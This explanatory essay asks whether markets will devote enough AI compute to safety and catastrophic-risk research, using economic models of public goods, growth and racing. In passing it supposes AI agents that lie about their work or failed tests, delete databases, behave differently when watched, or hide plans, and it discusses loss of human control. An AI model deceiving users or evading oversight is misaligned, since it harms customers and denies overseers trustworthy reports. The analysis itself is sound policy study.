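# Will Markets Devote Enough Computing Power to AI Safety and Catastrophic Risk Reduction?

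## What compute is spent on and what adequate funding would mean

Compute is the processing capacity of the specialized chips that train and run artificial intelligence (AI) models. The companies that build the most capable models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, divide a limited supply of it among serving customers, making their models more capable and making them safe. Customers pay to use current models and investors put in money in the hope of better ones, but it is less obvious who would pay for safety. The question is whether market forces will ever give AI safety, and the reduction of catastrophic risk more widely, as much compute as society should want. Catastrophic risk is the chance of harm on the scale of a society or of humanity, including extinction and the loss of human control over AI.

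### The uses of compute

Analysts count compute in chip-hours, arithmetic operations or money. Since a new chip can do the work of several old ones, they usually convert everything to the equivalent in one model of chip. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) uses the Nvidia H100, a common data-center chip. By that measure, OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025.

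In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, divides a company's compute into three uses. Inference means running a trained model, mostly to answer customers' questions, write their code and do other paid work. Capability research means training more powerful models and running the experiments that find better methods. Safety research is meant to make models less likely to cause harm by getting them to pursue the goals their developers intend, understanding what happens inside them, and testing them. All three run on the same chips, so a chip running safety research can't serve customers or train a more powerful model at the same time.

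Research needs so much hardware because researchers can come up with ideas and write the code to test them, but they need compute to run the tests and find out which ideas work (Tadepalli, 2026, *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*). Chips are also of no use without researchers to supply experiments worth running. The same holds for safety research, so a company that moved chips to its safety team without hiring anyone would soon see little return.

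Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies log every chip-hour and publish the totals, with separate entries for idle machines and for the classifiers that check customers' requests for misuse. Analysts usually count such monitoring separately from safety research. Some chip-hours also fit more than one category. A company may train its next model on a conversation that it first ran for a paying customer, and a method that makes a model more obedient may also make it more useful. Dean and Larsen would count any work that improves capabilities as capability work, even if it also serves another purpose. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, also prefer to err in that direction, and they concede that the boundary is too fuzzy for a perfect classification. Any published safety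 share, meaning the fraction of a stated compute total that goes to safety research, therefore depends on how the work was classified.

### Following one chip-hour

In October 2026, one hour on one H100 cost $2.74 in an index of actual rentals, while the median advertised rate was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). A company that has already signed the lease pays the rent however it uses the hour, so its decision depends on how much each use would bring in.

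Inference is the easiest use of compute to value. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, reported that Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, took in $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and spent $5.6 billion on compute. That is a little over two dollars of revenue per dollar of compute, or roughly $5.70 for an hour of compute costing $2.74. An hour spent serving customers earns more than this, because the estimate spreads the revenue over all of the company's compute, including research.

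It is also an average, but the company has to decide how to use the next hour of compute. While customers are waiting, that hour sells at the going price. Gan notes that Anthropic states in its stock-market filing that demand for compute has historically exceeded its capacity. Once no customers are waiting, the company can sell more only by charging less. Gan cites estimates that the short-run price elasticity of demand for language-model output is just above one, which means that a 1 percent price cut increases use by only slightly more than 1 percent and barely changes revenue. The value of further inference could therefore fall quickly once the company has met demand at the going price.

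An hour of compute spent on capability research earns no immediate revenue. Its value is the chance that the experiment it runs improves the next model, multiplied by the extra profit from that improvement and discounted for the wait. Some of that profit comes from customers the company would otherwise lose to a rival. Here too, each additional hour adds less than the one before. Tadepalli uses a model by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which the speed of software progress is proportional to research labor raised to the power 0.55 times research compute raised to the power 0.45. In this model, doubling compute with the same staff makes progress about 37 percent faster.

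Anthropic seems to put a high value on research compute. It calls itself "first and foremost a research lab" in its filing, and it keeps chips in research even though customers want more compute than it can sell them. Gan infers that Anthropic values a unit of research compute more than the revenue that unit would earn from customers. The inference is reasonable, though a company could also hold back chips because they are better suited to training models than to serving them.

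Suppose the safety team asks for the hour instead, to test whether a model behaves differently when it detects that someone is watching. The company has some selfish reasons to agree, since a safer model means fewer public failures and more trust from business customers, and the test may clear a release that managers would otherwise delay. But it would give up a sale or an experiment that can be worth well over $2.74. Buying more chips does not remove the problem, because the company faces the same choice with each new chip, and supply is tight. In the filing quoted by Gan, Anthropic describes its compute as "a single, fungible pool", so little except the company's own judgment stops an hour from being moved from one use to another.

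### What a market would choose and what a planner would choose

Repeat that comparison for every hour and the result is a market allocation: the company funds each use until its marginal private return, the gain to the company from one more chip-hour, equals that of the others. Suppose a company puts *i* hours into inference, *x* into capability research and *s* into safety research, and expects profits of R(*i*), D(*x*) and P(*s*) from them. Total profit is highest where

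R′(*i*) = D′(*x*) = P′(*s*),

with the prime marking the gain from one more hour. If an hour earned $9 in research and $6 in inference, the company would shift hours to research, and diminishing returns would narrow the gap until shifting no longer paid. Safety research gets hours under this rule only to the extent that it makes the company money. If even its first hour earns less than the last hour elsewhere, it gets none.

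No company follows the profit-seeking rule exactly, and some have legal reasons not to. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), such a company must balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of the people its conduct affects and a stated public purpose. Anthropic's directors may therefore spend more on safety than profit would justify, but the company still has to pay for its chips. The profit-seeking rule remains the natural benchmark for what market forces alone would do.

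The rule leaves out everyone who has no dealings with the company. An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people outside a transaction and so is not included in its price. For example, a household that heats with a wood stove pays for the logs but not for the harm its smoke does to the neighbors. The danger from a powerful AI model is also an externality. If people lost control of one, the harm would reach billions of people who never bought a subscription or a share, and the price of a subscription does not include that harm.

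A public good benefits everyone, whether or not they pay for it, and isn't used up by those who benefit. For example, a streetlight shines on every passer-by, including those who refused to contribute to it, and doesn't dim as more people use it. A lower chance of human extinction is a pure public good, since no one can sell it to some people and withhold it from the rest. A published safety method comes close, because rival companies can use it too. Other safety work, such as a filter tuned to one company's product, is mostly a private good. A later section discusses how far these features lead markets to spend too little.

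Economists describe the alternative with a social planner, an imagined decision-maker who allocates resources to maximize everyone's welfare. The planner compares the same three uses but adds to each the effect of one more hour on everybody else, written here as E:

R′(*i*) + E*ᵢ* = D′(*x*) + E*ₓ* = P′(*s*) + E*ₛ*.

The added term is positive for safety research because outsiders become safer. For inference, it includes what customers gain beyond the price they pay, minus any harm the model does in use. For capability research, it could be positive or negative, since better models may bring cures and cheaper goods but may also be harder to control. Suppose a company has divided its compute so that one more hour in any use would earn it $6. Suppose also that one more hour of safety research would spare outsiders an expected $20 of harm, while one more hour in either other use would bring them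 a net $4. The planner would value the safety hour at $26 and the other hours at $10, and would move hours into safety until the values were equal. With other numbers, the planner might move fewer hours or none. The case against the market depends on the size of these terms, which nobody observes directly.

Gan works out a narrower version of the planner's problem, in which a regulator minimizes the risk of catastrophe while limiting how much service customers lose. In that model, the value of extra safety compute is the danger still to come multiplied by the rate at which the compute adds knowledge. An hour of compute is worth more if it is used early, because what researchers learn from it protects against everything that follows. Returns also diminish steeply. Gan's assumptions imply that researchers need about eight months to halve the danger from a given model with 5 percent of compute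 in safety research, and nearly three months with all of it, so twenty times the compute makes them less than three times as fast. Gan fitted these rates to forecasters' judgments, and no one has measured them.

### Three meanings of "adequate"

People who say that AI safety is underfunded may be applying different tests. Economists usually call spending adequate when the last dollar buys a dollar of social benefit, which is the planner's rule expressed in money. This test requires putting a dollar value on survival. Economists use the value of a statistical life, which is the amount people give up for small reductions in their risk of death, scaled to one expected death avoided. Under this test, the right budget also depends on whether the research works. If no amount of research could reduce the danger, the right budget would be zero, however grave the danger was.

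Regulators of dangerous technologies often prefer to set a ceiling on risk, in which case spending is adequate if it keeps risk below the ceiling. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has suggested as an example that no leading company should incur more than a 1 percent existential risk per month. Gan (2026) explains in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* that monthly risks accumulate, so 1 percent a month gives about an 11 percent chance of catastrophe within a year. This makes the limit less strict than it may sound.

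Gan also estimates how much safety research a ceiling on danger would require. In a scenario based on the AI Futures Project's judgments, the most advanced model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows if safety research had made no progress. Cutting the danger by a factor of 57 takes about 5.8 halvings, which at the assumed productivity would require a company's entire compute for about 17 months. Development in the scenario can last at most 30 months, with 18 at full speed and 12 of delay before a rival catches up. If safety research were less than 0.57 times as productive as Gan assumes, no division of the compute could meet both the ceiling and the time limit.

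Under the remaining test, spending is adequate if safety knowledge keeps pace with capability. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made a similar comparison in September 2026 when he called on the industry to slow its work so that safety measures could catch up (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). In Gan's model, knowledge is a stock that scales down the danger of every later model, so keeping pace means that the stock reduces danger at least as fast as rising capability increases it. A company can meet that condition by putting more compute into safety or by pacing, which means deliberately slowing the development of its most capable models. With pacing, its safety budget could be adequate without growing at all. The test's weakness is that it ignores the starting level of danger. A danger that holds steady at 5 percent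 a month would pass, even though it amounts to about a 45 percent chance of catastrophe over a year.

The choice of test matters most when each dollar spent on safety research buys little protection. Someone weighing costs against benefits would then spend little on it and might put the money into something else, whereas someone committed to a ceiling on risk would have to spend far more or halt development. An estimate of the right budget means little unless its author says which test it uses.

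### AI safety and other catastrophes

AI safety research deals with dangers from AI models, but compute can also help against other dangers, for instance by speeding up the design of vaccines against a new virus. Most of the people who decide on such work are outside the leading AI companies, in universities, drug firms and government agencies. They have chips to work with. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the five best-supplied AI developers probably had less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. The rest was used for biology, robotics and recommending videos and posts, among other things.

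Demand from the big developers still affects these users, because they rent from the same market. Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that the price of a chip-hour had risen by about 30 percent that year, and named OpenAI and Anthropic as the most likely cause. A vaccine designer on a fixed grant can therefore rent fewer hours. For many catastrophes, however, the main shortage is of something other than chips. Preparing for a pandemic also takes factories and clinical trials, and finding dangerous asteroids takes telescopes. The funding history of those fields is evidence about how societies pay for protection that benefits everyone, but it is only indirect evidence about compute.

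There are four main views on whether the market will provide enough. Some economists expect growth to solve much of the problem, because people will pay more to stay alive as they get richer. Others expect markets to keep underfunding protection, because whoever pays for it gets only a small part of the benefit. Some of those who agree that markets underfund protection would put a price on the risk, for example through taxes or legal liability, and let each company decide how much compute to move to safety. The rest doubt that anyone can set that price correctly and want rules to fix the share directly. The AI Futures Project gives the example of reserving 25 percent of a company's compute for safety research that the company publishes.

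## The view that growth will pay for safety

Growth can pay for safety without anyone planning it only if something shifts compute toward protection as the economy expands. Economists have described two forces that could do this. Essential work becomes more expensive when it is scarce, and people value their lives more as they get richer. There is also a commercial argument, based on what customers will agree to buy.

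### Essential work becomes expensive when it is scarce

In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) asks how an economy with artificial general intelligence (AGI) would use its compute. He defines AGI as knowing how to turn compute into every kind of useful work. Restrepo is an economist at Yale and has served on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council since May 2025.

In his model, people and computers can both contribute to each kind of work, labeled ω:

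*X*(ω) = *L*(ω) + *Q*(ω)/α(ω).

Here *X* is the total amount of the work, *L* is the part people do, *Q* is the compute it uses, and α is the compute needed to replace one unit of human work. Output depends on the amount of each kind of work and doubles when all of them double. Restrepo assumes that total compute is limited at any moment but grows without bound.

He calls a kind of work a bottleneck if output can grow forever only if the amount of that work or its marginal product also grows forever. The marginal product (*MP* below) is the extra output from one more unit of the work. His examples include producing energy and feeding people. Arts and crafts are probably not a bottleneck, because the rest of the economy could keep growing without more of them.

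Suppose new compute goes into everything except energy. Output rises for a while, but each further unit of other work adds less because there is too little energy to go with it. An extra unit of energy, meanwhile, adds more and more. Energy producers can charge higher prices and outbid other users for chips, so compute moves into energy until one more unit of compute adds the same output wherever it goes:

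*MP*(ω)/α(ω) = *A*, for every kind of work that compute does.

This is the rule a company uses to divide its chips, applied to the whole economy, with output in place of profit. Suppose output equals *X*₁⁰·⁹ × *X*₂⁰·¹, where *X*₁ is ordinary production and *X*₂ is protection against disasters. If ordinary production grew a hundredfold and protection stayed the same, one more unit of protection would add about 63 times as much output as before, while one more unit of ordinary production would add 37 percent less. Once computers do all the work, this economy gets the most output by putting 10 percent of its compute into protection, however much compute it has.

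In his closing discussion, Restrepo lists "reducing existential risks", along with asteroid defense and fusion power, among the bottlenecks that may attract compute. Existential risks are risks of human extinction or of an equally complete and permanent loss. He offers this as an illustration and doesn't derive it from his model. His production function has no term for the chance of a catastrophe, so we can't use it to calculate how much compute work on reducing existential risks would attract.

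Restrepo comes closest to an AI company's choice between customers and research when he adds science to the model. He finds that the economy maximizes welfare in the long run by giving science a share of compute equal to

λ* = *g*/(βρ + (1 + β)γ*g*),

where *g* is the growth rate of compute, β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find, ρ is the rate at which people discount the future, and γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If compute grows by 30 percent a year, with β at 1, ρ at 2 percent and γ at 1.5, science gets about a third of it. But science in this model only makes production more efficient. Research that makes the economy less likely to end would need a term of its own.

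The bottleneck argument also assumes that the market pays for work according to what it adds to output. Restrepo studies a competitive equilibrium, which he describes as an allocation that maximizes output and pays each input its marginal product, so his market already does what an output-maximizing planner would do. This is a reasonable simplification for energy, since a power company can charge each household for what it uses and cut off those that don't pay. A seller of protection against catastrophe receives some price *p*, and compute moves into the work until *p*/α equals *A*, whereas a planner would continue until *MP*/α equals *A*. The two allocations match only if *p* equals *MP*, which requires that the seller be paid the full value of the risk reduction. The next section explains why buyers rarely pay for benefits that everyone shares.

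In the example above, if sellers of protection collect 1 percent of its value, the market puts about 0.11 percent of compute into protection instead of the 10 percent the planner would choose, and output is about 30 percent below its maximum. As total compute grows, the amount used for protection grows too, but it stays at about a ninetieth of the planner's amount.

Even a seller who could collect the full value might get the price signal too late. When energy runs short, factories slow down and prices rise, and producers have time to respond. But a shortage of protection against catastrophe may not visibly affect output until the catastrophe happens, and after an extinction no market would be left to respond. Restrepo's results also describe where the economy ends up as compute becomes abundant, which assumes that it survives until then.

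Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, question other parts of the model. They doubt that doubling labor and compute would always double output, because scarce materials such as rare earth minerals could limit growth. They also doubt that compute will grow without bound, since progress in chips has slowed and automating some tasks may remain too expensive for a long time. If compute stopped growing, the price of bottleneck work would stop rising. But they also note that as people get richer, they spend a larger share of their money on some things, such as health care. This shift is central to the argument from wealth, but Restrepo's production function does not allow for it.

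### Richer people value survival more

Jones (2016), in *Life and Growth*, starts from the observation that some new technologies save lives and others threaten them. Jones, an economist at Stanford, shows that under standard assumptions the value of life may rise faster than consumption, so that a richer society prefers safety to further growth. Jones (2010), in an early draft of *Life and Growth*, sets out a simple version in which a person's well-being in one period depends on consumption *c*:

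*u*(*c*) = *ū* + *c*¹⁻ᵞ/(1 − γ).

The constant *ū* reflects the value of being alive, and γ determines how quickly extra consumption loses its value. When consumption doubles, the benefit of one more dollar falls by about 29 percent if γ is 0.5 and by about 65 percent if γ is 1.5. Dividing the value of a year of life by a year's consumption gives

*ūc*ᵞ⁻¹ + 1/(1 − γ).

If γ is greater than 1, this ratio rises as people get richer. Someone who already eats three good meals a day gains little from a fourth, but would gain another year of good meals from an extra year of life. Suppose γ is 1.5 and someone who consumes $50,000 a year values a year of life at $200,000, four times their consumption. If their consumption doubled to $100,000, the same formula would put the value of a year at about $650,000, or 6.5 times their consumption.

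Jones then lets each generation choose how fast the economy grows, knowing that faster growth kills more people. If γ is below 1, people keep accepting some danger in return for more consumption. If that danger threatens everyone at once, growth continues until a catastrophe ends it, and such a catastrophe is certain to happen eventually. If γ is 1 or more, each generation chooses slower growth than the last, and both growth and the added danger eventually fall to zero. In a fuller version of the model, where researchers invent either consumer goods or life-saving ones, growth might slow from 4 percent a year to 1 percent but would not stop.

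Aschenbrenner (2020) applied this reasoning to existential risk. In his model, researchers can also work on either consumption or safety, and with moderate parameters the risk rises and then falls as the economy grows. Economists call this pattern a Kuznets curve and have used it to describe pollution, which may get worse as a poor country industrializes and improve once its people can afford to clean up. Aschenbrenner suggests that humanity may now be in a "time of perils", advanced enough to destroy itself but not yet rich enough to be willing to spend enough on safety.

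Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, work out a simpler model. Technology *A* sets the most that people could consume, and a planner chooses the fraction *x* that they do consume. The rest goes to safety, either directly or through bans on dangerous production. The hazard rate, which is the chance of catastrophe per year, is

δ = *kA*ᵅ*x*ᵝ,

where *k* is a constant, β is greater than α, and both are positive. Better technology raises the danger, while giving up consumption lowers it. The planner maximizes the discounted utility of consumption, multiplied at each date by the probability that civilization has survived until then.

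When technology is primitive, people are poor and the danger is small, so the planner spends nothing on safety. Later, the future becomes worth more and an extra dollar of consumption becomes worth less, until the planner starts to give up consumption for safety and the hazard rate falls. Civilization has a chance of surviving indefinitely only if γ is greater than 1. Otherwise, the hazard rate falls too slowly or not at all, and a catastrophe is certain to happen eventually.

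Trammell and Aschenbrenner take 1.5 as a central estimate of γ from the economic literature. In their simulation, technology improves by 2 percent a year and the hazard rate is now about 0.1 percent a year. The planner makes no sacrifice for safety for another 25 years, after which the hazard rate begins to fall. In the long run, consumption grows by only 0.8 percent a year, because a growing share of what people could consume goes to safety. The probability of surviving from today onward is about 65 percent. They concede that the long wait before any safety spending is unappealing, and a different hazard function would remove it.

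This argument is hard to apply to AI because the improvement is so slow. With the same parameters, the hazard rate eventually declines by about 0.4 percent a year, so it takes more than 170 years to halve. Trammell and Aschenbrenner chose their numbers for a danger that builds up over generations, whereas the AI scenario that Gan analyzed leaves at most 30 months. Extremely fast growth could speed up the decline, but it might also bring the danger sooner.

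There is some evidence that people behave as these models assume. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes the models as apparently consistent with the data and discusses the growth of health consumption. However, patients receive most of the benefit of the better treatments they buy. Rising health spending therefore shows that richer people pay more for their own survival, but it is much weaker evidence that they will pay for everyone's survival.

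The wealth argument is therefore about what people want, and someone still has to act on those wants. In Jones's simple version, each generation chooses a single growth rate for the whole economy. Trammell and Aschenbrenner explicitly assume a planner, who can be impatient but counts the benefit of survival to everyone. In their simulation, the planner discounts the future at 2 percent a year. A market could reach the same result only if those who create the danger had to pay what other people would pay to avoid it.

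The model can show roughly what happens without such a payment. Suppose that whoever sets safety policy counts only 1 percent of the value of civilization's future, perhaps because the rest belongs to other people. With the total value held fixed, the simulation's parameters imply that this decision-maker starts giving up consumption for safety about 150 years later than the planner. By then the hazard rate has reached nearly 4 percent a year, compared with a peak of just under 0.2 percent under the planner. Wealth does eventually lead to safety in this example, but the chance of surviving the delay is about one in six.

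Similar doubts arose soon after Aschenbrenner's first draft appeared. In the online discussion *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a reader endorsed criticisms by the researcher Carl Shulman, who argued that treating safety policy as one collective choice assumes away most of the problem. A planner for the whole world would build no nuclear weapons, because there would be nobody to use them against. Countries build them because they fear each other, and getting richer gives them more to spend on weapons without removing that fear.

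Economists have begun to model rivals instead of a planner. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model firms that choose between speed and safety. Above a critical market size, the firms race even though each can expect to lose from achieving AGI. Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but whether this makes a catastrophe more or less likely depends on whether the market is above or below that size. Currie (2026), in a draft of *Existential Risk and Growth in AI Races*, finds that if racing raises consumption, the competitors eventually become rich enough to stop, but the outcome before then is often worse than a planner would choose. The wealth effect can therefore still occur under competition, but the models do not guarantee that it will occur in time to prevent a catastrophe.

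Another dispute is about where the danger comes from. According to a *Summary* of work by the philosopher David Thorstad, Aschenbrenner's original model treats consumption as the source of existential risk, but the most worrying risks plausibly come from advances in technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner reply that their newer model withstands this criticism because its hazard rate depends directly on technology. In that model, if civilization is on course to become safe, faster progress shortens the time it spends in danger. In their simulation, a sudden ten-year leap forward raises the probability of survival by about 0.7 percentage points.

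That result holds when the danger comes from having a technology. If it comes from developing the technology, faster progress can raise or lower the total risk. The danger from training a new AI model and finding out what it does seems to be at least partly of this second kind. In a revised *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the growth rate that minimizes risk is typically positive and may easily be high. This is an argument against permanent stagnation, but it gives little guidance on how a company should divide its chips between safety and other work. A later section covers the estimates in Jones's more recent *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?*

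### Customers avoid dangerous products

The commercial argument is that customers will pay for safety, even without a planner or a richer public. AI companies increasingly sell agents, AI models that carry out long tasks with little supervision. A business that gives an agent access to its code or bank accounts bears the loss if the agent deletes a database or lies about its work. It will pay more for an agent that does neither, so the agent's developer has a reason to fund safety research.

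Suppose an agent saves a customer $100 per task but ruins one task in a thousand, at a cost of $50,000. The expected loss is $50 per task, which leaves a net benefit of $50. Halving the failure rate would raise the benefit to $75, and the seller could charge up to $25 more. Across a million tasks, the improvement would be worth $25 million. As agents become more capable, customers give them larger tasks and each failure costs more, so the reward for preventing failures should grow with both capabilities and the company's sales. A company that neglected safety would lose business to its rivals.

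Customers might pay for protection against catastrophe without meaning to. If the methods that stop an agent from lying about a failed software test also stop a much more powerful model from hiding its plans, then sales of reliable products fund research that protects everyone. On this view, the most capable models will also be the safest, because nobody would trust an unsafe model with valuable work.

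One way to follow the argument through a whole economy is to look at GATE, a growth model that Erdil, Potlogea, Besiroglu and colleagues (2025) describe in *GATE*. They built it at Epoch AI to simulate how AI takes over human work. At each moment, a planner divides the available compute *C* between training and inference:

training + inference ≤ *C*.

Training lets AI do more kinds of tasks, while inference supplies "digital workers" for the tasks AI can already do. Because the tasks complement one another, those that only people can do limit output, which gives the planner a reason to train better models. The planner shifts compute between training and inference until both offer the same return. The planner also decides how much of the economy's output to spend on chips, on research into better chips and software, and on ordinary capital such as factories.

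Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a shorter account of the model, reports that investment in compute may exceed 10 percent of world output, about 50 times its level at the time. While automation is under way, growth could be 2 to 20 times its recent average of about 3 percent a year. Epoch AI advises against reading these results as precise forecasts. With the default settings, the model immediately assigns 20 percent of world output to AI development, which Epoch AI calls unrealistic.

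GATE includes safety only indirectly. It assumes that AI can do any task once it has enough compute and good enough software. If an agent that deceives its users doesn't count as doing the task, that requirement already includes whatever safety work customers need. The commercial argument also treats safety as part of making a product that works.

GATE has no catastrophe term. Its planner maximizes the discounted utility of consumption, without multiplying it by a probability of survival as Trammell and Aschenbrenner do. The planner would therefore never allocate compute that reduced the risk of extinction but automated no tasks. GATE's forecasts of rapid growth show how large the resources available for safety might become, but they are not evidence that anyone would use those resources for safety.

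GATE acknowledges that a planner may behave differently from a market. Its planner may invest too much in research compared with real companies, which can't collect all the benefits of their discoveries, so the model includes an optional setting that reduces the perceived return from better chips and software. A similar correction for catastrophic risk would first require adding that risk to the model.

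The commercial argument has the same gap when a failure harms people other than the customer. Suppose each task in the earlier example also carries a one-in-a-trillion chance of a catastrophe that costs the world $100 trillion. The expected cost is $100 per task, twice the agent's net benefit of $50, so society would be better off without the agent. But if the loss fell evenly on eight billion people, a purely self-interested customer would still buy the agent, because their share of the expected cost would be about a millionth of a cent per task.

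Customers can learn from experience that an agent breaks software, but they also can't learn that way about a catastrophe that has never happened. They would have to rely on tests, and the seller knows more about the tests than they do. The commercial argument therefore depends heavily on whether research into ordinary failures also prevents catastrophic ones, which a later section examines through the behavior of AI companies. If it does, customers could fund a good deal of protection without intending to. If preventing catastrophes takes different research, a company could sell very reliable agents and still have little commercial reason to pay for that research.

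## The view that markets underfund catastrophic risk reduction

Anyone who pays to make a catastrophe less likely also protects people who paid nothing, and cannot charge them for it. On this view, markets will spend too little on such protection, no matter how rich people become or how reliable they want their products to be. Competition may widen the shortfall, because a company that slows down to work on safety can lose its lead to one that doesn't.

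### Adding up everyone's benefit

The economist Paul Samuelson worked out in 1954 how much of a public good a society should produce. Suppose one more unit of protection costs *c* dollars' worth of other goods, and person *i* would give up at most *bᵢ* dollars to have it. If these amounts add up to more than *c*, a planner could collect slightly less than *bᵢ* from each person, pay for the unit and leave everyone better off. Each further unit is worth less than the one before, so the planner runs out of such deals when

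*b*₁ + *b*₂ + … + *bₙ* = *c*.

In words, the sum of everyone's marginal benefits should equal the marginal cost. Bread doesn't require this sum because a loaf feeds only one household, so each household can buy bread until another loaf is worth no more to it than the price. Protection against extinction covers everyone at once, but a buyer acting alone still stops when their own *bᵢ* equals *c*. Suppose a million people value protection equally, and doubling the amount of protection halves the value of a further unit to each of them. A lone buyer would then stop at a millionth of the amount that Samuelson's condition requires, and nobody else would have a reason to buy more.

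Samuelson also saw why a market would not arrive at the right amount. People who must pay according to their own benefit do better by understating it and relying on others' payments. Like the lone buyer, an AI company leaves out the benefit that safety research brings to others. In the planner's rule for dividing chip-hours, this outside benefit is *E*ₛ, the sum of *bᵢ* over everyone except the company.

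### An illustrative example

Suppose an AI company could spend $1 billion on safety research that would cut the chance of a catastrophe by 0.01 percentage points, or one in 10,000. The catastrophe would destroy the company and, with it, its owners' $1 trillion stake. The research is worth one ten-thousandth of that stake to them, or $100 million. They would lose $900 million by funding it, so a company that cared only about profit would turn it down.

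Now suppose the catastrophe would also kill all 330 million Americans. If the value of a statistical life is $10 million, each of them would pay about $1,000 for a one-in-10,000 cut in their risk of death. The cut is worth $330 billion to them in total, so by Samuelson's condition the research is well worth its cost. The company could try to sell it to them for $4 each, but anyone who refused to pay would get the same protection.

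The conclusion depends on how much the research reduces the risk. If $1 billion of research cut the risk by more than 0.1 percentage points, the owners would pay for it themselves. If it cut the risk by less than about 0.00003 percentage points, it wouldn't be worth the money even to all Americans together. Between those two figures, which differ by a factor of 3,300, the research would be worth funding for Americans as a whole, but the owners wouldn't fund it. Nobody has measured where real safety research falls, but the range is wide enough that the argument holds without a precise estimate.

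### Rivals, other countries and future people

A company that pays for safety research captures only part of even its commercial value. If the company publishes a method for catching AI agents that lie, it can no longer charge extra for being the only one to have it. Keeping the method secret would protect the company's profits but leave its rivals' customers, and anyone else the rivals' models might harm, less safe.

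Innovators in general face this problem. Yale economist William Nordhaus estimated that they captured only about 2.2 percent of the total benefit of innovation in the nonfarm business sector after the Second World War, according to *Who Gains from Innovation?*, a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research. Their share starts at about 7 percent and then erodes. At the average rate of 2.2 percent, a safety method worth $1 billion to users of AI would earn its inventor about $22 million.

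Rivals copy better training methods too, so this alone doesn't explain why a company would favor capability research over safety research. But people buy more capable models, and Nordhaus's average of 2.2 percent of a huge benefit can justify a large research budget. In the illustrative example, the owners capture about 0.03 percent of the benefit, roughly a seventieth of that average. Andrew Leigh, an economist and a minister in the Australian government, makes a similar comparison in his lecture *The economics of human extinction* (Australian Treasury, 2026). He argues that dangerous capabilities bring their developers profit or strategic advantage, while much of the benefit of defenses goes to rivals and future generations, so economies develop the capabilities too readily and the defenses too slowly.

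Governments can tax people who would rather not pay, which solves the problem within a country but not between countries. If the same catastrophe would also kill the 7.9 billion people outside the United States, and they valued their lives at only $1 million each on average, they would gain another $790 billion from the research. If the United States considered only its own citizens, it would ignore that benefit but still have good reason to fund the research. A country of 400,000 people who valued their lives as highly as Americans do would gain only $0.4 billion, so it would leave the research to others.

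People who have not been born yet can't pay for risk reduction. Leigh points out that they also can't vote, bargain, buy insurance or sue, so their interests count only as far as people now alive choose to consider them. How much they should count is disputed. On some ethical views, people who never come into existence lose nothing, and a high discount rate gives the distant future little weight. Leigh notes that at 5 percent a year, one life today outweighs 8 billion lives 500 years from now. The gap in the example above is $330 billion even without counting future people.

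Leigh doesn't assume that governments will correct this underfunding. Voters can see a minister respond to a crisis, but they can't see a disaster that was prevented. Market failure is therefore a reason to look for other funding, but that funding may not come.

### One best effort and the weakest contributor

How much free-riding matters depends on how contributions combine. Barrett's 2007 book on global public goods, *Why cooperate?*, distinguishes goods that one country or a small group can supply from goods that depend on whichever state contributes the least. The world gets the largest contribution in the first case and the smallest in the second. The book also discusses goods that depend on the sum of all efforts, and goods that require states to refrain from doing something.

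AI Impacts (2016), a research group that studies the future of AI, used these types in a post about making AI friendly to humans. Its examples of a single best effort include knowledge and asteroid defense, which at least one country will probably find worth funding alone. Nuclear non-proliferation requires mutual restraint, which is difficult because many countries have strong reasons to want a deterrent.

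AI safety combines several of these types. Discovering a method that keeps models under control is a single best effort, because everyone can use the best method that anyone finds. Applying it is closer to a weakest-link problem. Suppose two careful companies each have a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe and a careless one has a 10 percent chance. The combined risk is 11.8 percent. It falls to 10.9 percent if both careful companies halve their risk, and to 6.9 percent if only the careless company halves its risk.

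One rich country or company might therefore fund a good deal of the research out of self-interest and still be in danger from someone who doesn't use the results. This problem is smaller for methods that take little money or effort to apply, and larger for methods that slow a company down, because using those also requires mutual restraint.

### How a race reduces safety

Economists and philosophers have modeled races in which being careful puts companies at a disadvantage. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman 2013; journal version 2016) describes *n* teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability *c* between 0 and μ and chooses its level of safety precautions *s*, from 0 for none to 1 for complete safety. The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. It then succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

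A team's payoff is 1 if it succeeds and 0 if anyone causes a disaster. If another team succeeds, the payoff is 1 − *e*, where *e* is "enmity", or how much the team minds losing. At an enmity of 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If all teams take the same precautions, each wins with probability 1/*n*. A team that cuts its precautions by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning in place of a rival is worth *se* to it. The cut also raises the chance of disaster by ε in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which costs it ε/*n*. The gain and the cost balance when *se*/μ = 1/*n*, so in equilibrium

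*s* = μ/(*en*),

or complete safety if the formula gives 1 or more. With μ and *e* both equal to 1, two teams choose precautions of 0.5 and face a 50 percent chance of disaster. Five teams choose 0.2 and face an 80 percent chance.

A planner would set *s* to 1 for every team. The most capable team wins whenever all teams take equal precautions, so the race creates all this danger without changing who wins. Teams choose complete safety on their own when μ is at least *en*, which happens when there are few teams, they don't much mind losing, or skill matters far more than cutting corners. In this example, two teams with an enmity of 0.5 would do so.

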